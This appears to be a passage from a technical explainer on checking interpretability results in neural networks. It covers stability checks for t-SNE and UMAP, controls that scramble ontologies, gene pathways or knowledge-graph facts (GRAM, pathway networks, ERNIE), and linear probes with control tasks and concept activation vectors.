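t-SNE and UMAP involve chance, so repeated runs can give different pictures. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times on each of the smaller ones. They rotated, shifted and scaled each map to match a reference map as closely as possible and measured the difference that remained. It varied widely from one dataset to another. For a set of points arranged in circles, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts who used the same settings could have disagreed about how many clusters there were.

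Even patterns that reappear in every run can mislead. Nylund and colleagues also projected points from a three-dimensional bell curve, which is one smooth cloud without subgroups. The maps were almost identical across 1,000 runs, and all showed the same denser and sparser patches. These patches came from accidental clumps in the sample, which reappear every time because a new seed changes the algorithm's random steps but not the sampled points.

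Changing the data slightly is a better test. Before each run, Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the points or left some out. They then aligned the maps and took the median position of each point. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the spurious patches without much effect on the average quality of the maps. Larger amounts began to damage the fine detail.

Choosing another method does not avoid the problem. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) tested popular ways of interpreting tabular data, including nine dimension reduction methods, by splitting the data differently and adding noise. The interpretations were often unstable, and no method was consistently the most stable across datasets.

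### Finding the step that went wrong

If an expected group is missing from a plot or appears in pieces, the cause may be the data, the choice of neighbours, or the drawing. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, score the links between neighbours before t-SNE or UMAP draws anything. For each point they compute

precision = (weight of links to points with the same label) / (weight of all its links)

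When precision is low, the links join points with different labels, so those groups are likely to merge in the map. There is also a recall score, whose looser version is 1 when all the points with a given label are connected, directly or through other points with that label. When recall is low, the group may split into separate pieces.

An example with three well-separated clusters of 50 points each shows the effect of perplexity on t-SNE. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small ones. From 5 to 68, both scores were 1. Precision fell to 0.92 at 80 and to 0.37 at 149. If all the other points counted equally as neighbours, precision would be 0.33, because 49 of the 149 other points are in the same cluster. The links at a perplexity of 149 therefore carried almost no information about the clusters.

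Real groups differ in size and shape, so one setting may not suit them all. Van der Hoorn and colleagues used t-SNE to map 19,029 nerve fibres from eight known bundles in a brain. At the common default perplexity of 30, t-SNE split the bundles into many subclusters. An automatic search selected a perplexity of 606. The links within one bundle held it together only when perplexity reached 1,331, but at perplexities that high some of the other bundles were no longer well separated. An ontology has broad and narrow categories, so a map may show "heart disease" as one group but lose the individual heart diseases, or show the individual diseases but scatter the broad group.

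The scores can also help identify a fault in the drawing. In one UMAP run, a bundle appeared in two pieces with another bundle between them. In a second run with the same settings, it appeared whole. The bundle's recall was very high, so the links had connected it and the split arose when UMAP laid out the points.

### A checking procedure

The following checks are for plots of a hidden layer coloured by a known concept. Researchers should choose the settings and write down the expected pattern before seeing the results, since anyone who makes twenty plots and publishes the best one can find a pattern in noise.

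1. Run the projection with several seeds and show all the maps, or their median. This catches clusters and gaps that depend on the random steps of one run. If the program always starts from a PCA layout, the seed may change very little, and the starting layout has to vary as well.

2. Vary the perplexity, or the number of neighbours in UMAP, over a range that suits both the smallest and the largest group of interest. This catches groups that broke up because the neighbourhoods were too small, or merged because they were too large. A pattern that appears at only one setting needs support from elsewhere.

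3. Repeat the projection on random subsets of the inputs or with a little noise. This catches accidents of the sample that look the same with every seed. A fresh set of inputs is better still, if the researchers have one.

4. Compare each point's neighbours before and after the projection. If K is the set of its k nearest points in the full space and M the set of its k nearest points in the map, the share it has kept is |K ∩ M| / k. For a random map of n points this would average k/(n − 1), which is about 0.002 for 15 neighbours among 6,400 points. Points that are in K but not in M reveal tears, and points that are in M but not in K reveal false overlaps. The average can hide a tear, because a long strip cut once loses neighbours only along the cut. Drawing lines between points that are neighbours in the full space makes the cut visible. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*,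 include such lines in a tool for exploring the layers of language models. Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, offer another local check, which estimates how strongly the map stretches or shrinks the surroundings of each point. Their method assumes that the map is locally smooth, so its estimates are least reliable at a tear.

5. Calculate the separation in the original space. If a plot seems to show a clear gap between two diseases, the silhouette score of those two labels in the full activation space shows whether the gap is large there too. This catches exaggerated clusters, which the neighbour check cannot do. In the example with C = 100, every point has the same neighbours in the same order as before, but the silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. The labels must come from the field's knowledge and not from clusters that someone picked out in the plot. The measure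 also has to fit the claim. Sevastjanova and colleagues point out that scores based on distances can be low for PCA and UMAP even when the clusters in the map match those in the full space.

6. Shuffle the labels many times and recompute the score. This catches numbers that are high for reasons unrelated to the concept. If 90% of patients have one label and 10% the other, a point and its neighbour share a label by pure chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, so a neighbourhood hit of 82% means nothing. Shuffling also supplies the baseline that d'Aquin's scores for rare artistic movements lacked. When several inputs come from the same patient, whole patients should swap labels. Otherwise the similarity between one patient's scans is enough to beat the shuffled score. Shuffling cannot detect a second property that goes along with the concept, such as the desert behind the camels.

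7. Run the same inputs through an untrained network of the same design, preferably with several sets of random weights. This catches groups that were already present in the inputs, such as the digits that Rauber and colleagues found well separated under random weights.

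## A medical ontology in a diagnosis model, and the test with scrambled knowledge

When designers build prior knowledge into a network, some of the order in a picture of its hidden layers can come from the design. The control is to train the same network with wrong knowledge and see whether the picture and the accuracy change. GRAM, a network that predicts diagnoses, is a good example because its developers published a picture, accuracy figures and a control of this kind together.

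### How GRAM represents a disease

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from standard lists such as the International Classification of Diseases. In *GRAM*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) trained networks on three sets of such records. The largest, from the American health provider Sutter, covers 258,555 patients and 10,437 codes. An ordinary network for this kind of data learns a separate *embedding*, a vector of a few hundred numbers, for each code. If a code appears only a few times, the network has very little data for learning its embedding.

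GRAM lets related diseases share data through an ontology that groups the codes into broader and broader categories, up to a single root. Every category has an embedding too, and the vector for disease i is a weighted average of its own embedding and those of all its ancestors:

gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ, summed over j in A(i), with αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

Here A(i) contains the disease itself and its ancestors, and eⱼ is the embedding of node j. A small network f scores how well each ancestor goes with the disease, and GRAM converts the scores into weights:

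αᵢⱼ = exp(f(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(f(eᵢ, eₖ)), with k also running over A(i)

Training can adjust a category's embedding whenever any disease in that category appears in a record, so a rare disease benefits from data about its relatives. GRAM adds up the vectors of all the codes from one visit, squashes each sum to a value between −1 and 1, and passes the result to a recurrent network that reads the patient's visits in order. In the main task, this network predicts which of 283 groups of diagnoses will appear at the next visit. Training adjusts the embeddings, the scoring network and the recurrent network together.

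### The plot and the conclusion drawn from it

Choi and colleagues ran t-SNE on the vectors gᵢ of 2,000 randomly chosen diseases from the Sutter model. Each point is a disease code, coloured by its top-level category. Diseases in the same category lie together, and the plot as a whole follows the ontology closely. Networks trained without the ontology produced much less orderly plots. The most orderly of these came from Skip-gram, which learns embeddings only from which codes occur together, so some medical structure can be learned from the records alone.

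Choi and colleagues inferred from the plots and the accuracy figures that medically meaningful representations are "necessary for predictive models to cope with data insufficiency". This is true only if the order in the plot affects the accuracy and a network without that order does worse. The formula for gᵢ gives reason to doubt that the plot can support either condition.

### How much order the formula supplies before training

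The following calculation is not in *GRAM*, but it needs only the formula above. Suppose that each disease has four ancestors, including the root, so that A(i) has five nodes, and that all five weights are 1/5. Let the embeddings be independent random vectors of the same length r. In a space of several hundred dimensions, such vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so the products between different embeddings are close to zero. For two diseases that share k of their five nodes, this leaves

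gᵢ · gⱼ ≈ k r²/25 and ‖gᵢ‖² ≈ 5 r²/25, so the cosine is about k/5

Two diseases with the same parent share four nodes and have a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine is about 0.4 or 0.6 for more distant relatives within a category, and about 0.2 for diseases that share only the root. The squared distance between two diseases that share k nodes is about 2(5 − k)r²/25, so diseases from different top-level categories lie twice as far apart as siblings. The diseases therefore have the layout of the ontology before the network is trained on any patient data.

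The root has little effect on this. Choi and colleagues found that it played no significant part in the trained attention weights. Removing it from the average changes the two cosines to 0.75 and 0. Diseases from different categories are still twice as far apart as siblings, because a shared root cancels when the vectors are subtracted. t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters, so it would probably show clear groups for either version.

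Suppose a researcher shuffles the disease names among the lowest positions of the hierarchy, so that a form of pneumonia might sit among the fractures. Shuffling the names does not change the geometry, so the cosines are still 0.8 for siblings and 0.2 across categories. If the researcher colours the points by the shuffled categories, the plot before training looks as tidy as one made with the correct ontology.

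Training can change the weights and therefore the layout. Choi and colleagues show the weights for four diseases in a related network that predicts heart failure. For unspecified essential hypertension, which is very common in the records and has only two siblings, the network put most of the weight on the disease's own embedding. For a rare form of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with five siblings, it put most of the weight on the highest ancestor shown. With random embeddings, a weight of 0.8 on the disease itself and 0.05 on each of four ancestors would lower the cosine between siblings from 0.8 to about 0.015. A weight of 0.8 on the parent and 0.05 on each of the other nodes would raise it to above 0.99.

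The trained plot may therefore differ a lot from the starting layout. Comparing the silhouette score of the top-level categories before and after training would show how much, but Choi and colleagues plotted only trained networks. Their main plot also comes from a variant, GRAM+, whose embeddings start from counts of which codes occur together. Before counting, they added the ancestors of each visit's codes to that visit, so this version used the ontology twice. The version with random starting embeddings gave a very similar plot, which suggests that the weighted average is enough to produce the order.

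### The control with random ancestors

Choi and colleagues also trained a version of GRAM in which each disease had five ancestors picked at random from the same hierarchy. The plain network in their comparison learned a separate embedding for each code. Another baseline replaced each code with its parent category, which reduced the 10,437 Sutter codes to 578, and fed these categories to a plain network.

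For the Sutter records, they measured Accuracy@5, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the network's top five predictions. They reported it separately for five bands of diagnoses, from the rarest to the most common. MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care patients, has many more codes per visit, so they used the top 20 predictions there. For heart failure, they used the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

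| Task | GRAM | Random ancestors | Plain network | Parent codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter, rarer diagnoses (20th to 40th percentile) | 0.2987 | 0.2700 | 0.2691 | 0.3078 |
| Sutter, most common diagnoses | 0.4895 | 0.4853 | 0.4951 | 0.4924 |
| Intensive care, most common diagnoses | 0.6363 | 0.4494 | 0.6243 | 0.6387 |
| Heart failure, all training data (AUC) | 0.8447 | 0.8226 | 0.8314 | 0.8258 |

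For the rarer Sutter diagnoses, the correct ontology raised accuracy by about three percentage points over both a random ontology and the plain network. Random ancestors gave almost no gain, so the benefit must come from the medical content rather than from averaging embeddings. This is good evidence that prior knowledge helped, which the plot could not have shown.

The advantage disappears for the most common Sutter diagnoses. GRAM scored only 0.0042 higher with the correct ontology than with random ancestors, and the plain network beat both. The tables give one value per network and no measure of variation between runs, so a difference this small may be noise. The plot shows 2,000 diseases chosen without regard to frequency, and it looks orderly throughout. It doesn't show that the ontology helps with some diagnoses and not with others, or that all the networks fail on the rarest fifth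 of Sutter diagnoses, where GRAM scored 0.0042 and the plain network 0.0080.

Replacing codes with their parents gave higher accuracy than GRAM in all five Sutter bands and all five intensive-care bands. GRAM+ did better than this baseline on rarer diagnoses but not on common ones. The baseline also uses medical knowledge, but only one level of it, and it gives sibling diseases identical vectors. So for predicting the next diagnoses, most of the useful knowledge may simply be which codes belong together. The task setup could also explain some of the baseline's success. Choi and colleagues sorted the diagnoses to be predicted into 283 groups from the same family of classifications as the ontology, so replacing codes with their parents brings the inputs closer to the labels. They report similar performance with a different hierarchy, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

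In predicting heart failure, a single yes-or-no label, the network using parent codes scored lower than the plain network. GRAM scored highest. With only 30% of the training data it reached 0.8340, slightly above the 0.8314 that the plain network reached with all the data. Averaging a disease with its ancestors seems to have kept distinctions that the parent codes lost.

The word "necessary" is therefore too strong. The plain network was slightly more accurate than GRAM on the most common Sutter diagnoses, although its plot shows little medical order. GRAM did better on the rarer ones, and the control shows that this improvement came from the correct ontology, but not that it came from the clusters in the plot.

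### Reading a scrambled control

A comparison with scrambled knowledge splits the total gain into two parts:

score(correct) − score(none) = [score(scrambled) − score(none)] + [score(correct) − score(scrambled)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the machinery with meaningless content, and the second is the effect of replacing that content with correct knowledge. For the rarer Sutter diagnoses, the first effect is 0.0009 and the second is 0.0287, so nearly all of the total gain of 0.0296 comes from the correct knowledge.

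The second bracket can be large mainly because wrong knowledge lowers accuracy. On the common intensive-care diagnoses, GRAM's accuracy was 0.1869 higher than that of the version with random ancestors, but only 0.0120 higher than that of the plain network. The random ancestors had lowered accuracy by 0.1749 compared with the plain network, which accounts for most of the apparent benefit of correct knowledge. The comparison therefore needs a plain network as well.

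Using random ancestors also removes most of the family structure, not just the medical content. The Sutter hierarchy has at least 578 categories available as ancestors. If two diseases each draw five at random, they share on average no more than 25/578, or about 0.04, so most pairs share none. The true hierarchy has families of diseases with several ancestors in common, while the random version has hardly any. Shuffling the disease names would be a stricter control, because it would keep the number and sizes of the families and change only their members. If GRAM still did better with the correct names, the mere presence of families could not explain the advantage.

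### Scrambled gene pathways

Biologists often build networks around *pathways*, groups of genes that take part in the same process in a cell. In the simplest design, each hidden unit stands for one pathway and receives input only from that pathway's genes. This removes most of the possible connections, often more than 97%. The network then has fewer weights to learn, which can help by itself when there are thousands of genes and only a few hundred patients.

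People still infer the value of prior knowledge from orderly pictures. In *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration* (2025), da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues trained a network to compress breast cancer data into one activity score per pathway and reconstruct the data from the scores. When they clustered the patients by these scores, the groups matched the known subtypes of breast cancer. They took this to show that pathway knowledge "enhances both interpretability and predictive power".

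But the main picture shows only 32 of the 186 pathways, chosen because their scores were most informative about the subtypes. A similar picture with all 50 pathways from another collection suggests that this selection is not the only reason for the order. The subtype labels are a bigger problem because, as da Costa Avelar and colleagues note elsewhere, they were defined by gene expression (the measured activity of genes), which is also an input to the network. Many summaries of gene expression would therefore separate the subtypes. Training the same network with scrambled pathways would show whether the correct pathways add anything.

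Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran this test on a large scale. They selected 20 published networks but could test only 15, because the other five lacked usable code or data. The networks predict such things as cancer survival, Alzheimer's disease and the response of cells to drugs. For networks with pathway units, the prior knowledge is a table aᵢⱼ that contains a 1 if gene i belongs to pathway j and a 0 if it does not. Caranzano and colleagues moved the 1s around at random but kept the number of genes in each pathway,

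dⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

the same as before. A pathway with 50 genes therefore became a group of 50 random genes, and the network had exactly as many connections as before. For networks that read pathways as graphs or images, they randomised the links or the genes in a similar way.

Caranzano and colleagues trained each network and its scrambled version on 20 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Both versions used the same settings, which either they or the original developers had chosen for the real pathways, so any bias should have favoured the real pathways.

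None of the 15 networks did significantly better with real pathways. Three of them, MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN, did significantly better with scrambled ones, though the differences were small. PathDNN explained 80.1% of the variation in drug response with real pathways and 80.6% with scrambled ones. For P-NET, a well-known network for prostate cancer, the AUC was 0.899 with real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with different parts of its structure scrambled. That difference was not significant.

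One random table might happen to be a good one, so for five networks that trained quickly enough, Caranzano and colleagues made 30 scrambled versions and trained each of them 20 times. The first version was typical. They also varied the share of missing connections between 60% and 99% and found that the share set by real pathways was no better than the best alternative, and significantly worse in two of the five networks. Since they picked the best alternative by its test results, this comparison somewhat favours the alternatives.

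"No significant difference" is a stronger finding for some networks than for others. Cox-PASNet, which predicts cancer survival, scored 0.672 with both real and scrambled pathways, with a spread of only 0.002 between runs, so even a very small advantage would have been visible. PASNet had an AUC of 0.600 with real pathways and 0.608 with scrambled ones, so neither version had learned much, and both varied by more than 0.06 between runs. If the 20 runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02. A real benefit of that size could easily go unnoticed, although a paired test, which compares the two versions on the same split, may be more sensitive.

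A network's design can also hide the benefit of prior knowledge. PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, has a pathway layer and a second route that receives all the genes regardless of pathway. It scored 0.974 with both the real and the scrambled pathways. If the second route alone can produce the answer, scrambling the pathway layer won't change the score, however good the pathways are.

### Do scrambled networks find the same genes?

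Researchers also use pathway networks to discover which genes matter in a disease. If a network with scrambled pathways finds known disease genes just as well, the original network's success is no evidence that the real pathways helped identify them.

Caranzano and colleagues checked this in four networks by scoring how much each input contributed to the predictions. In both versions of PINNet, genes from a database of Alzheimer's research had significantly higher scores than other genes. DeepKEGG's 100 highest-scoring inputs included 21 known tumour genes when the network used real pathways and 20 when it used scrambled ones. For the other two networks, the rank correlation between the full rankings from the real and scrambled versions was 0.4 in PASNet and 0.56 in BINN, which classifies patients by their proteins.

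The PINNet and DeepKEGG results support the claim that these networks can find disease genes without correct pathways. If a gene's activity differs between patients and healthy people, a network can detect this whatever group the gene belongs to. But counts of 21 and 20 do not show that the two lists contain the same genes, and they need comparing with the number of tumour genes among 100 random inputs. The correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how strongly two training runs with the same real pathways correlate. If that correlation is also about 0.5, scrambling has changed nothing, but if it is 0.95, scrambling has changed a lot.

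That second comparison matters because these networks can be unstable. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review by Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), reports that overlapping units and connections make the learned weights vary, which makes explanations less robust. It also describes a method for pruning a drug-response network built on biological knowledge. The pruned network used up to 90% fewer genes and was more accurate than the original, so much of the supplied structure was not helping it. Of the studies reviewed, 54 compared their network with one that had no biological structure. That comparison measures only the total gain, so a test with scrambled knowledge is needed to find out how much of the gain comes from the biology.

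### Random facts in language models

Researchers can run the same test on language models, using facts in place of genes. Developers take facts about the people and things in a text from a *knowledge graph*, a large collection of statements such as "Adam Smith, place of birth, Kirkcaldy", and supply them to the model. Some methods add the facts to the text, and others convert them to vectors and add those to the model's hidden layers. With the facts available, the model then learns a task, such as naming the relation between two people in a sentence.

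In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023), Fu, Zhang and colleagues tested five methods by replacing the matching facts with random ones during this last stage of training and during testing. They ran each comparison five times. On a task of identifying what type of thing a phrase refers to, the model ERNIE scored 75.33 out of 100 with matching facts and 75.37 with random ones. K-BERT, a model that labels medical terms, scored 94.00 with matching facts and 93.89 with random ones. Most other differences were also below one point, in either direction. Fu and colleagues then replaced the facts with random numbers in three of the models, and the scores again hardly changed.

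ERNIE still beat its underlying language model, which had no added knowledge and scored 73.56 on the same task. Fu and colleagues suggest that any additional input, even noise, may work like data augmentation, which means training on slightly altered examples so that a model relies less on accidental details. ERNIE may also have benefited from the matching facts it received during an earlier and much longer stage of training, which the experiment left unchanged. The result shows only that the facts supplied in the last stage made no difference on this task.

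Fu and colleagues suspected that the knowledge graphs were too large and complicated for the models to learn from in the last stage. In a separate experiment, the advantage of matching facts over random ones tended to shrink as they added more facts per text. They then tried much simpler knowledge. For a text about Grumpy Cat, they added only that Grumpy Cat is a cat and that a cat is an animal. On FewRel, a test of recognising relations in sentences, the model scored 87.34 with matching knowledge, 83.43 with random knowledge and 84.89 with neither, so scrambled controls can detect useful knowledge. On the task where ERNIE had shown no difference, the gap between matching and random simple knowledge was only 0.38 points, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the small size of that dataset.

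The main experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards. In a small trial with ChatGPT, accuracy was 88% both without added facts and with a full set of facts, and 92% with the simple knowledge. The trial had no condition with random simple knowledge, so it can't show whether the higher accuracy came from the content or just from the extra words.

### How many of the facts got in?

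Random facts may do as well as matching ones because the model never absorbs most of them. In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) tried to measure how many of the added facts had changed two models, ERNIE and K-Adapter. They recorded each model's vectors for people, places and other entities before and after the developers added knowledge. They then trained a small network to predict the new vectors from the old ones by mixing each entity's vector with those of its neighbours in the knowledge graph. If Kirkcaldy's old vector helps predict Adam Smith's new one, the fact that links them has probably changed the model.

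The small network gives each neighbour a weight, and Hou and colleagues counted a fact as integrated if its weight was above 0.1. By this measure, both models had integrated fewer than 30% of the facts. In K-Adapter, the share was about 11% for places of birth but below 0.01% for dates of birth. Facts that appeared in more training sentences were no more likely to be integrated.

The figure of 30% depends heavily on the threshold, which Hou and colleagues chose by rule of thumb. The weights of an entity and all its neighbours add up to 1, so no more than nine can be above the threshold of 0.1. If an entity has 20 neighbours and the model has absorbed all the links equally well, each weight is at most 1/20, or 0.05, and every fact counts as missing. This could help explain why facts about well-known entities such as China scored so low in K-Adapter. It can't be the full explanation, because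 ERNIE did better with highly connected entities.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Hou and colleagues removed the knowledge that, by their measure, the models had not absorbed, then trained both models again. For K-Adapter, this meant keeping only about 10% of the sentences used to add knowledge. Its score went from 75.94 to 75.95 on one task and from 76.69 to 76.59 on another. Removing the absorbed knowledge hurt performance more. K-Adapter therefore did not need most of the material for these two tasks, whatever percentage it had actually absorbed.

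### What it can mean when scrambling makes no difference

Even the unscrambled knowledge may be incomplete or inaccurate. Caranzano and colleagues point out that pathway databases cover only some genes and treat pathways as fixed, although real pathways change with the state of the cell and with disease. In PINNet, 8,922 genes share 7,095 links to pathways, so at least 1,827 genes have no pathway. Inaccurate pathway knowledge may do no better than random links, even where accurate knowledge would help. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments can test such knowledge directly. If it implies that two genes have related effects, biologists can switch off each gene and compare the results.

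A network may also tolerate errors in its map. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* that training can remove false links. That would explain why some wrong links do little damage. But a network can rely on the true links only if the map contains them, and a fully scrambled map contains few.

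Another possibility is that the data already contain the added knowledge. With enough examples, a network can learn which diseases go together. This would explain why GRAM's ontology helped with rarer Sutter diagnoses but not with the most common ones. In the heart-failure task, GRAM's lead over the version with random ancestors was 0.0337 with a tenth of the training data and 0.0221 with all of it.

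In gene data, the useful information may be spread so widely that any group of genes captures it. The average pathway in PASNet has 49 genes. If one gene in ten reflects how aggressive a tumour is, the chance that 49 random genes include none of these is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%, so nearly every scrambled pathway would contain the signal. To test whether a few strong genes were hiding the benefit of the pathways, Caranzano and colleagues removed the most predictive inputs step by step. The real and scrambled versions still performed equally well at every step.

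Simulated data can help to separate these explanations, because the researchers know which relations they built in. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on P-NET, developed two ways of simulating such data in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. They accept that the conditions under which biologically-informed networks perform well "remain poorly understood". If a network does no better with the correct map even when the simulated outcome depends on that map, the problem is the network or the amount of data, not the biology.

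Average accuracy can also hide real benefits. GRAM's gain on rarer diagnoses would be hard to see in a single score dominated by common ones. Correct knowledge might also make a network more reliable at another hospital or more consistent from one training run to the next, but researchers have to test for each separately. Correct knowledge also affects how researchers can interpret a hidden unit. A biologist can at least learn something about DNA repair genes from a unit that receives only those genes, whereas the same unit in a scrambled network summarises a random collection of genes, even if the predictions are equally good.

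Researchers have to intervene on a trained network to find out whether it uses a concept. Comparing a training run that had correct knowledge with one that had scrambled knowledge is not enough. A network with correct pathways may rely on its DNA repair unit for every prediction, while the network with scrambled pathways reaches the same accuracy in another way. Conversely, an ontology might help a network early in training, when it has seen few examples, but play no part in its final predictions.

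## Looking for a named concept: probes, concept directions and maps

PCA and t-SNE reveal a concept only if it accounts for much of the variance or affects which points are neighbours. In the camel network with the activation vector (0.1c, s), the animal determined the answer but hardly showed in the plot. Researchers who already know which concept they want can look for it directly by training a probe, then use the probe to draw the plot.

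### From a probe to the axis of a plot

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. For labelled inputs with activation vectors x, the researcher looks for weights w and an offset b that make

w·x + b

high for inputs with the concept and low for inputs without it. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. If the concept is a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, the sum is itself the prediction. Ridge regression is a common way to find w. With the centred activation vectors as the rows of X and the centred target values in y, it minimises

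‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The term with λ penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit accidents of the sample.

A linear probe's weight vector w is a direction in activation space. The probe's output depends only on how far an activation vector x lies along w, so plotting each input at w·x gives an axis for the concept. For the other axis, the researcher can use a second probe or the direction of greatest variance at right angles to w.

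A plot of activations along a probe's axis looks like a PCA plot. But PCA ignores the labels, while the probe's axis is chosen to separate the labelled classes as well as possible, so some separation is bound to appear in the data used to fit the probe.

With enough units, the probe can separate its training inputs under any labels. Suppose a layer has 512 units and the researcher has records for 200 patients. Then Xw = y is a set of 200 equations with 512 unknowns. Unless the activation vectors are linearly dependent, it has an exact solution for any y, including labels of +1 and −1 assigned by tossing a coin. Plotted along that w, the 200 patients fall at exactly two points, one for each label. For new patients with coin-toss labels, position along w would be unrelated to the label, and the probe would be right about half the time. The plot should therefore show only held-out inputs that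 were not used to fit w or choose λ.

Held-out inputs also have to be unrelated to the training inputs. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the locations of places and the release dates of artworks. They kept all of each artist's works on the same side of the train-test split, so a probe could not date a song from the singer's identity. They also kept the buildings of each New York complex together.

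### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on held-out data does not rule out every shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe predicting the part of speech of words. The probe can learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence. New sentences contain mostly the same words, so a memorised word list also works on the test set.

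Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and relabelled the whole dataset, so that every occurrence of a word had the same random label. Knowledge of grammar is no help with these labels. A probe can only recognise the word and memorise what goes with it. They then defined

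selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers, using 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On the real task alone, the two probes would have looked equally informative. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is a popular way to restrain probes, did not consistently help.

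An example with invented numbers shows what selectivity measures. A network reads clinical notes, and a researcher wants to know whether one layer encodes if a drug is a current or a past treatment. Half of the mentions are current. For the control task, each drug name gets a random label, "current" or "past". Suppose a linear probe can memorise the labels for 20% of the mentions and guesses the others:

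control accuracy = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

A larger probe memorises 80% and scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. On the real task, the linear probe scores 90% and the larger one 92%, so their selectivities are 30 and 2 points. The larger probe might get most of its 92% from a memorised list of drugs that patients usually take at present. Its low selectivity doesn't prove that it does, but its score can't rule this out.

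For an ontology, a simpler safeguard is to leave whole disease codes out of the probe's training, which is possible because a code always belongs to the same category. If a probe trained on some heart diseases recognises others as heart diseases, it cannot be relying on memorised labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that a control task gives each word one label everywhere, even though a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The control can then be trivial memorisation that bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a new type of probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its real score. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. A likely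 cause of this conflict is the assumption that the activations contain nothing useful for the control task. If the activations identify each word clearly, even a modest probe can do well on random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs complicated weights or many examples requires more bits, so the measure reflects how hard it is to reach a given score, and researchers don't have to tune the probe's size by hand.

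A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position does not fully explain their scores.

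### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Researchers run the same probe on an untrained network to find out what training added. Hewitt and Liang did this using recurrent layers with random weights, fed with ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe was 96.3% accurate on the random layers and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second trained layer. Accuracy alone suggests that training those layers added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on recognising words.

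A linear probe on the raw input shows how easily the concept can be detected without the network. This control should be paired with a probe on the untrained network, because a hidden layer may have more values than the input, and even random combinations of the input can make the concept easier for a linear probe to detect.

### Concept activation vectors

None of these controls involves the network's output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measure how the output responds to a small step in the concept's direction. To study stripes in a network that recognises zebras, they collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then train a linear classifier on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The *concept activation vector* is the unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards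 the striped examples.

Let h(x) be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations x in that layer. The sensitivity of the score to stripes, for one photograph, is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

For every zebra photograph, Kim and colleagues calculate the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped". They report the fraction of photographs for which this rate is positive, which they call the TCAV score.

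The camel network from the first section has output y = 0·c + 2·s, so its gradient is (0, 2) for every photograph. The derivative along the animal direction, (1, 0), is zero, although a probe recovers the animal perfectly. The derivative along the background direction, (0, 1), is 2. Because the derivative depends on how the later weights affect the output along a direction, it comes closer than probe accuracy to measuring whether the network uses a concept.

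The same network shows why a single TCAV score means little. Because the gradient is the same everywhere, any direction that points even slightly towards desert scores 1, and any that points away from it scores 0. A "concept" made from random photographs would therefore score 1 about half the time. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time with different random photographs. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, this test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras.

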